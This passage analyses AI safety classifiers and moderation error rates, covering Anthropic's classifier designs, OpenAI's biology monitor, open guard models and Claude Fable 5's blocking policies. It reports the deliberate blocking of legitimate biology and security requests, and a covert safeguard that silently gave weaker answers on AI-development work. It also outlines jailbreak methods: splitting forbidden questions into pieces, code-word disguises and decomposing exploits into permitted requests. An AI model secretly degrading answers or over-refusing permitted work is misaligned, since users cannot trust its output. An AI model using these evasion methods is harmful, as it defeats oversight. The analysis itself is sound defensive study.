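| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The removal totals come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the numbers of appeals come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The share of people who appealed barely changed, but the success rate of appeals doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals became more common. This natural experiment is imperfect because the pandemic also changed what people posted and YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals.

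YouTube reduced the harm from these mistakes by not giving strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for most removals without human review. Removing more videos also had the benefit of catching most of them before many people saw them. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) reports that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. YouTube nevertheless planned to bring back more human review that September.

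### Why a reversal rate isn't a false positive rate

The 50% success rate in 2020 applies only to the 2.9% of removals that people appealed. If platforms decide appeals correctly, the share of all removals that were wrong is

wrong removals = (share appealed × share of appeals reversed) + (share not appealed × share of those that were wrong)

Appeal figures provide only the first term, which for YouTube was 1.4%. If none of the other removals were wrong, precision was 98.6%. If 10% of them were wrong, it was about 89%, and if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it was 50%. People whose videos break the rules may not bother to appeal, but others give up on a legitimate video because they expect to lose or don't know how to appeal. Platforms could settle the question by having people review a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed.

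A platform's false positive rate is the share of legitimate posts that it removes, which is usually far smaller than the share of its removals that are wrong. According to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide in that quarter, about 0.7% of all uploads, and reinstated 8.95 million. The reinstated videos made up 4.4% of removals but only about 0.03% of uploads. If TikTok was right to restore them, its false positive rate was at least 0.03%, and any uncorrected wrongful removals would raise that figure.

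## Layered classifiers on language models

A company that runs a language model has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, whereas a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake. Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse harmful requests. Because jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards) can defeat this training, Anthropic also runs separate classifiers alongside the models.

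An operator with two classifiers can block whatever either one flags, or only what both flag. Suppose each flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of legitimate ones, and their errors are independent. The first rule blocks 99% of harmful requests and about 0.2% of legitimate ones, while the second blocks 81% and 0.0001%. Anthropic's 2025 system used the first rule, and its 2026 successor is closer to the second.

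### Written rules and synthetic training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first system. It starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, for example, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The developers turn the rules into classifiers in three steps:

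1. A language model trained only to be helpful writes requests that cover all the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The developers train two classifiers, themselves language models, on the results and on a pool of harmless requests.

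If a new kind of misuse appears, the developers can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real ones. Sharma and colleagues consider the rules about permitted content essential for limiting refusals.

The input classifier checks the prompt. After every token of the answer, the output classifier scores how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful. When a score exceeds the threshold, the service stops the answer, so a legitimate user may lose an answer halfway through. The software also has to stop at once. In an early test, a bug let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

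### What the 2025 version cost

An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. To reduce this, the developers expanded the list of permitted topics, varied the training data more and reset the thresholds. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the limits were 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals for longer conversations and a 5% false positive rate for single messages. This method fixes the acceptable friction in advance, whereas the cost rule weighs friction against the harm from a missed jailbreak.

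Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in automated tests, the share of attacks that got harmful help fell from 86% to 4.4% with the improved system. The system needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. Refusals rose by 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 0.38 percentage points. The increase was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be zero or about twice as high.

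These results cover only rules about chemical weapons. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. A version that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers and more training data caught more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate, so some of the improvement came from a better ROC curve rather than a different point on the old one.

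They tested the layers separately on a sample of prompts from people paid to attack the prototype. With only the model's own training as a defense, about 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful help in only 16% of cases, because the attackers had often changed the question to get it past the classifiers.

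### Reading the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of getting past the older design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, for example across a computer program, and asks the model to put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers using code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. An output classifier that never receives the prompt lacks the context to interpret them.

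These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a disguise, but only 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find other disguises that lower accuracy even less.

Lowering the output classifier's threshold enough to catch talk of food flavourings would also flag cooks. The 2026 system instead uses an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt, then scores the prompt and answer together as each batch of tokens arrives. Like the account-history signal in the earlier worked example, this adds information without lowering the threshold. Attackers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, and refusals on live traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. The two designs guarded different Claude models, so part of the change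 in refusals may come from differences in traffic. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run because a larger model processes the answers.

### The cost of a cascade

A cascade reduces this cost by checking everything with a cheap classifier and passing only suspicious cases to a costlier one. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages per exchange and e is the share that the first stage escalates, then

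average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With the second stage's cost set to 1, the sum is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The whole cascade uses 43% as much compute as running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, the figure would be 33%, so large further savings require a first stage that uses less compute. The measured saving over the single exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, mainly because the new second-stage classifier needs only a third as much compute.

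A cascade also makes false positives at the first stage less serious, because a mistaken flag there uses a little computing time instead of causing a refusal. Out of a million exchanges, the cascade in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* would send about 100,000 to the second stage and refuse about 360. Under the cost rule, the first threshold should therefore be much lower than the second.

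### A probe inside the model

The final version replaces the first-stage classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which it needs in order to choose the next token. The probe gives each activation a weight and adds them up:

z = w · ψ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here ψ is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, z is the raw score and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A naive Bayes spam filter uses a similar sum, with words in place of activations.

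The probe takes little compute because it reuses activations the model has already calculated. In an example by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Checking every token creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token of a 1,000-token answer had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, about 0.1% of harmless answers would trigger a flag. The probe therefore uses an average of the latest scores. In training, the average covers 16 tokens:

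z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is −1.4, which gives a 20% probability of harm. The token that scored 8 would give 99.97% on its own. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

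The second change concerns the training labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations can open with the same harmless chemistry question before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would label the opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and so push the probe towards a 50% score for anyone who asks that question. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by how high the probe scores it:

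loss = sum over t of wₜ × BCE(y, p̄ₜ)

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / (sum over all tokens s of e^(z̄ₛ))

In these formulas, y is the label, p̄ₜ is the probability calculated from the averaged score, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability.

With two averaged scores, −3 and 2, the weights are 0.7% and 99.3%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the high score is a false alarm and gets nearly all the weight, so training focuses on lowering it.

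Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, then tested these changes on about 7,000 exchanges written by attackers. The probe worked best with both changes and activations from every layer of the model, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%. It did better than the first-stage classifier of the earlier cascade and nearly as well as the second-stage one. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so refusing everything it flagged would have put more of the burden on scientists and students.

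Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool because a model's activations are harder to manipulate than its final answer. But the Gemini classifier that Kramár and colleagues chose, which also works from activations, missed many more attacks once a language model had rewritten them as stories.

### Combining the two scores

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the raw scores from the two stages:

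final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a score of 3, that score on its own corresponds to a 95% probability of harm. If the second-stage classifier gives it a score of −5, the final score is −0.6, or a 35% probability. The question would get through if the threshold were above 35%.

Averaging two classifiers' scores helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. In the earlier worked example, averaging two scores that are each as good as the original and have independent errors would cut the false positive rate from 2.3% to 0.06% at the same detection rate. The rate would be 0.7% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and would stay at 2.3% if both scores always made the same errors.

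Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the second-stage classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks on which they compared the pairs, which may slightly exaggerate the gains, but equal weights did almost as well.

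### A month of shadow deployment

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system as a shadow deployment on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the escalated exchanges.

The formula for average compute predicts the reduction well. With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the average is about 0.055, one-eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction, and about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The table sets the older design's compute at 100.

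| System | Relative computing cost | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system was the hardest to break in tests with paid attackers, but it flagged slightly more traffic than the two earlier systems. Because it blocked nobody during the shadow deployment, the figures don't show how often users would have rephrased a refused request or how attackers would have reacted.

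Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system. Strictly, it is a flag rate, which also includes harmful requests. An average over all traffic is also a poor guide to the rate for particular groups. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that a later Claude model refused ordinary medical exam questions, though the cause is unclear.

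The 87% drop is relative to the 0.38% refusal rate measured in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design, which refused only 0.073% of queries in its first week on live traffic. The drop from that rate is 32%. They don't explain why the older design's two rates differ, but stricter calibration probably accounts for much of the gap. They set the rebuilt system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a much tighter limit than those used in 2025. The 2025 rate also comes from a small sample of whole conversations rather than individual queries.

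The range of forbidden topics can't explain the lower figure, because the rebuilt system covered all four kinds of weapon, and a 2025 version with the same scope had refused about 1.74%.

### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a 2025 safety report on a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, describes a two-tier system that checks all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier first decides whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning monitor assesses how dangerous it is.

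Detecting a topic is easier than detecting signs of misuse, which Anthropic's probe looks for from the start. An attacker has to hide the subject as well as the purpose to get past a topic filter, but the filter also sends every honest biology question to the more compute-intensive tier. If 8% of requests were about biology, the filter would escalate at least 8% of requests, however harmless they were. Code words and fragmented questions could still get past it, because they hide the subject too.

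OpenAI sorts biological content into three main categories: help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use, high-risk dual-use biology, and general science that wouldn't enable anyone to do laboratory work. The dual-use category includes practical help with modifying or growing viruses and other self-replicating agents, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can include work on vaccines and medicines. If the monitor blocks this category, some legitimate researchers lose help even when the monitor sorts every request correctly, and an error rate based on OpenAI's categories wouldn't count those refusals as errors.

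According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI reported that its monitor caught 84% of harmful cases in one test set. The model's own safety training prevented harmful answers to 88% and 97% of requests in two other sets. If the two safeguards failed independently, about 2% of attacks like those in the 88% set would get past both. But a request worded cleverly enough to defeat the training may also be harder for the monitor to recognise. These percentages don't measure how many legitimate biology questions OpenAI's system blocks.

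### Open guard models

Developers who don't have their own classifiers can download a guard model, a classifier made to run alongside any language model. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, compare many of them on three sets of labelled prompts. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

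F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives some of the results as percentages. GuardReasoner dates from 2025, and CoLaGuard, LatentGuard and LR-GUARD from 2026.

| Guard model | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 77.3 | 76.8 | not given |
| WildGuard | 81.9 | 88.9 | not given |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 83.1 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| CoLaGuard (8B) | not given | 89.4 | 75.3 |
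| LatentGuard (8B) | not given | 88.3 | 81.2 |
| LR-GUARD, trained on AEGIS2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| LR-GUARD, trained on WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| LR-GUARD, trained on ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Islam and colleagues' LR-GUARD scored from 73.8 to 88.9 on WildGuardMix, depending on its training data. The newer designs differ by much less on that set. A developer whose users write differently from those in the training data may therefore get results far below the best scores.

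An F1 score also hides the balance between misses and false alarms. On a test set that is half harmful, three guard models could all score 88 with very different false positive rates:

| Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79% | 0.8% |
| 88% | 88% | 12% |
| 79% | 99% | 26% |

Even the lowest of these is 16 times the 0.05% Anthropic reports, but the comparison makes guard models look worse than it should because test sets contain many more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic does. A developer can learn more from a trial on real requests, such as the one Wróbel and colleagues ran.

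Some guard models write out their reasoning before deciding. One of them, ARBITER, writes the most plausible innocent reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and compares them. This could help with a security student's question that sounds like an attack, but writing so much text is slow. Its successor, LR-GUARD, replaces the text with 32 trained placeholder tokens that it processes in one pass. LR-GUARD was 19.4 times as fast as ARBITER when handling one prompt at a time, with similar accuracy. A developer could also keep ARBITER as the second stage of a cascade, where it would examine only a few percent of requests.

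### What the first stage misses

The second stage of a cascade never examines a harmful exchange that the first stage lets through. If d₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates and d₂ is the share of those that the second stage catches, then

detection rate = d₁ × d₂

If the first stage flags 95% of harmful exchanges (d₁ = 95%), the system can't catch more than 95%, however good the second stage is. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold of their earlier cascade low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. On stored attacks, a cascade with a probe stopped more than the second-stage classifier did alone and used about a hundredth of the compute. For those attacks, the gain from combining two scores outweighed the probe's misses. A new disguise that kept the probe's score low could reverse that result.

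Checking the answer as it grows makes it harder for an attacker to find such a disguise, because the score has to stay low throughout. The probe keeps scoring until the answer ends, and a single average above the threshold escalates the exchange.

An operator can look for missed attacks by sending the second stage a random sample of the traffic that the probe did not escalate. If the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, checking 1% of the rest would increase the second stage's workload by about 17%. If one harmful exchange a day got past the probe, the sample would include one only about every 100 days. An attacker who got 100 such messages past the probe would have a 63% chance of having at least one checked, but the second stage could still miss it.

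## Blocking borderline requests on purpose in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as the most capable model it had made available to the public. It deliberately set the model's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A small group of vetted organisations can use the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. In the three months after the release, Anthropic publicly changed which requests were blocked several times.

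### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin. Classifiers miss some harmful requests, particularly disguised ones, so Anthropic blocks anything that doesn't look clearly safe. It gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier release and expected this to frustrate users.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and every request that would help an attacker scores at least 70 when plainly worded. If the threshold is 70, a disguise that lowers scores by 15 points lets through harmful requests that would have scored up to 85. If the threshold is 50, the same disguise lets through only requests that would have scored between 50 and 65, which are probably harmless. An attacker then needs a disguise that lowers scores by more than 20 points to get anything useful. However, the lower threshold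 also blocks everyone whose undisguised request scores between 50 and 70.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. In the example, both would lower the scores of some harmful requests by more than 20 points, so the margin wouldn't stop those requests.

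A safety margin makes a filter block more legitimate requests from the start, even if the attacks it guards against never come. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, if an operator lowered the threshold from 2 to 1 before attackers adapted, the filter would still catch 84% of harmful requests after they did. But it would flag 15.9% of legitimate requests from the first day, instead of 2.3%.

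In July, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity requests it wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block. "Dual use" means that attackers and defenders need the same help.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
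| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Most of the safety margin lies in the low-risk category. A professional hired to test a client's defences falls into the high-risk category, so the classifier blocks this legitimate user on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. By that definition, refusing the professional isn't a false positive, so Anthropic's false positive figures can leave out much of the burden on security staff.

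### Why fallback costs less than refusal

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) usually answers it, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic argues that this is far better for the user than a refusal, because Opus 4.8 can handle most legitimate requests well.

Under the cost rule, an operator can justify blocking many more requests if they fall back to a weaker model instead of being refused. Suppose refusing a legitimate request does one unit of harm, falling back does a tenth of a unit, and letting Fable help an attacker does 10,000 units. Refusing is worthwhile once the probability that a request is harmful reaches about 0.01%, and falling back once it reaches 0.001%. If 0.005% of biology requests were harmful and the operator couldn't tell which, it should send all biology requests to the weaker model and refuse none.

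This calculation assumes that Opus, the weaker model, gives attackers no dangerous help. If Opus provided half as much as Fable, fallback would prevent only half the harm, and its cut-off would double to 0.002%. The fallback model therefore has to be good enough for ordinary users but too weak, or too well guarded, to help attackers much.

Fallback also disrupts long tasks more than single questions. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and it may fall back again if it still contains the flagged request. The classifiers check files, search results and stored memories, so a harmless message can trigger a fallback because of something the user never typed. Software that uses the model through Anthropic's API falls back automatically only if its developer has set that up.

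Benchmark results in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, give a rough idea of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, but Fable ran with its safeguards on, and Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards flagged. Chance may explain part of the five-point gap, and ordinary programmers may trigger the safeguards less often than the benchmark does.

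### What "under 5% of sessions" includes

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption, not a false positive rate.

The figure also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's classifiers flagged in the shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. But flags come in clusters, so the actual share of requests could be higher or lower.

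The effect on individual users varied widely around the average. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist could lose access to it in nearly every session while most programmers noticed nothing. This may also explain why Fable 5 refused ordinary medical exam questions in the tests described earlier.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

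Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad biology block. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Biologists whose questions fell back to Opus 4.8 still had the model they would have used during the delay. This is a good argument for a temporary block, but it weakens the longer the block lasts.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

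Fable 5 also had a safeguard against use in frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models. When the safeguard detected such a request, the model deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers began to protest within hours of the release.

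Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement explaining the original choice. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

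Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters depends on the attacker seeing every decision, which supports part of this reasoning. If attackers can't easily tell which rewording worked, the operator may not need as wide a safety margin. But attackers still get some feedback when decisions are hidden. Someone who asks for code to train a language model can run it, measure its speed and compare it with another model's code.

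Hiding the safeguard makes each mistake more harmful, as with silently dropped email. Someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend hours on bad code. If a hidden false positive does ten times as much harm as a visible one, users are better off with the visible safeguard as long as it makes fewer than ten times as many mistakes. Hidden limits also affect people the filter never flags, because anyone who gets a poor answer on AI development has to wonder whether it was deliberate.

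Hiding the safeguard also made its accuracy hard to check. Users can't report false positives they don't notice, and the 0.03% estimate covered all affected traffic, not just false positives.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. By September, it listed frontier AI development among the three categories with its lowest false positive rates, but it didn't publish the rates. The visible safeguard covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and building systems for training a model across many computers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the category. Showing users a notice doesn't address Jeremy Howard's objection to the original policy. Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, had objected that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while limiting others.

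### A reported bypass and a stricter classifier

Three days after launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

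Anthropic classed the bypass as minor. In its tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

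The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish how much more. By Anthropic's account, these extra false positives helped stop something attackers could already do with other models, so the direct security benefit was small.

The cost rule can still favour the stricter classifier if c_FN, the cost of a miss, includes the loss of service that follows. One reported bypass led to a suspension of almost three weeks, which hurt legitimate users far more than a few extra fallbacks would have. It is harder to judge whether the bypass was minor, because the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting the controls lifted. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily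 strong.

### Source code and compiled programs

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, has a more permissive rule on searching for software flaws. It may search source code, but its classifiers block searches of compiled programs, the form in which customers usually receive software. They also block writing exploits and testing a system by breaking into it. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic describes the source-code rule as the only change from Fable 5's safeguards.

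The rule uses the form of the software as a clue to the user's purpose. A company fixing its own product has the source code, while someone attacking a commercial product often has only the compiled version. But attackers can download the source code of open-source software, and defenders sometimes have to check a supplier's program without the source code. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to search a compiled program.

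This rule is easier to apply than Fable 5's earlier one because a classifier can usually tell whether a user has supplied source code or a compiled file. Anthropic wanted the earlier rule to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, but a classifier can't easily tell how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

Anthropic's tests give some support for allowing searches for flaws while blocking exploit writing. On its OSS-Fuzz test, in which models try to find and exploit flaws in open-source software, Opus 5 made some progress in 79.4% of trials and Mythos 5 in 80.0%. Opus 5 reached the highest level of exploitation only four times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The newer Mythos 5.1 made progress in 78.7% of trials and reached the top level 17 times. Once anyone could use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, letting a Fable model do the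 same gave attackers little extra help, but the gap in exploit writing between Opus 5 and the Mythos models was still large.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* predicts, from testing, that the model's cyber classifiers will intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. This figure includes both justified and unjustified interventions. If the source-code rule was the only change, the searches it covers must have caused most of Fable 5's cyber interventions. However, the announcement also calls the classifiers proportionally less restrictive than Fable 5's, which suggests that Opus 5 may also have a smaller safety margin.

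### Fewer biology fallbacks

In August, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier and reported that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the classifier's rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. After the update, Fable 5 could answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

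If the traffic was comparable, at least 85% of the biology fallbacks under the old classifier were for requests that Anthropic now lets through. Anthropic attributes the drop in fallbacks to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones. Anthropic also moved the boundary so that the safety margin covers fewer requests, and the 85% figure doesn't separate the two effects.

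The figure is also almost no help in estimating missed harm. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 biology fallbacks, ten of them for people trying to make a weapon, and the new one causes 1,500, including those ten. If the new classifier missed all ten, it would cause 1,490 fallbacks, and the reduction would be 85.1% instead of 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no detection or miss rate.

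In September, Anthropic instead said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions agree only if such questions caused nearly all the fallbacks. For example, if ten of every 100 fallbacks had been for dual-use research and still occurred, the other 90 would have to drop to five, or by 94%, for the total to fall by 85%.

### Better detection or a looser rule

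Fable 5.1, released on September 1, adopted Opus 5's source-code rule. Anthropic's announcement describes the resulting improvement both as 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and as around 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* repeated the false-positive figure, and Axios reported the intervention figure. Interventions include justified blocks, so the two measures would normally fall by different amounts.

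Anthropic acknowledges that part of the reduction comes from allowing searches for flaws. The table uses invented numbers to show how a rule change and a more precise classifier could together produce a 60% drop.

| Reason for the intervention | Fable 5 | After allowing source-code searches | After also flagging less ordinary coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching source code for flaws | 350 | 0 | 0 |
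| Ordinary coding and debugging | 450 | 450 | 200 |
| Exploits, break-in tests and compiled programs | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 400 |

In this example, the changed rule accounts for 35 of the 60 percentage points. If source-code searches had caused 600 of the original interventions, the changed rule could have produced the whole reduction even if the classifier hadn't improved. Anthropic hasn't published the actual split.

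Other results in the system card suggest that the classifier did improve. Anthropic took cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and compared how many the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer. These tasks, such as secure coding and patching known flaws, were already meant to be allowed, so the new source-code rule can't easily explain the difference.

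A higher threshold could also have reduced these blocks, but it would have missed more attacks. However, Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could see when it was blocked and try again. A better classifier should produce this combination of fewer false alarms and similar resistance to attack. The evidence is limited because the attacker's tasks were artificial and a language model judged which sessions counted as defensive.

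Anthropic's published results on missed harm come from tests. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially every example in a set of harmful cyber requests, so the set is too easy to reveal any remaining weakness. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use ones. Neither test measures what share of harmful requests gets through in live traffic, where attackers choose their own methods and successful attacks may go unnoticed.

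Human testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In ten sessions, they split an attack into permitted requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a type of flaw works. In four of these sessions, they produced a working exploit with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own. Widening the safety margin enough to stop this method would also block many ordinary programming questions.

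Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's, although both models are allowed to search source code. For every 100 cyber interventions by Fable 5, Anthropic's figures imply about 40 for Fable 5.1 and 15 for Opus 5 on the same work. The comparison is rough because the Fable 5.1 figure applies to Claude Code sessions, while the Opus 5 figure comes from testing that Anthropic doesn't describe. Anthropic says it chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has stronger cyber skills.

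By October, the wider biology restrictions had spread to the Opus line, and Anthropic had expanded its verified access for security professionals. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5, a more capable successor released in September, has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Opus 5 doesn't switch to another model for biology questions, so a virologist who upgrades to Opus 5.5 may find that Opus 5 still answers many of their questions.

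## Verified access, appeals and charges for blocked requests

A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own systems, may ask for the same exploit in the same words as a criminal. In such cases, an operator can check who is asking or charge for each blocked request.

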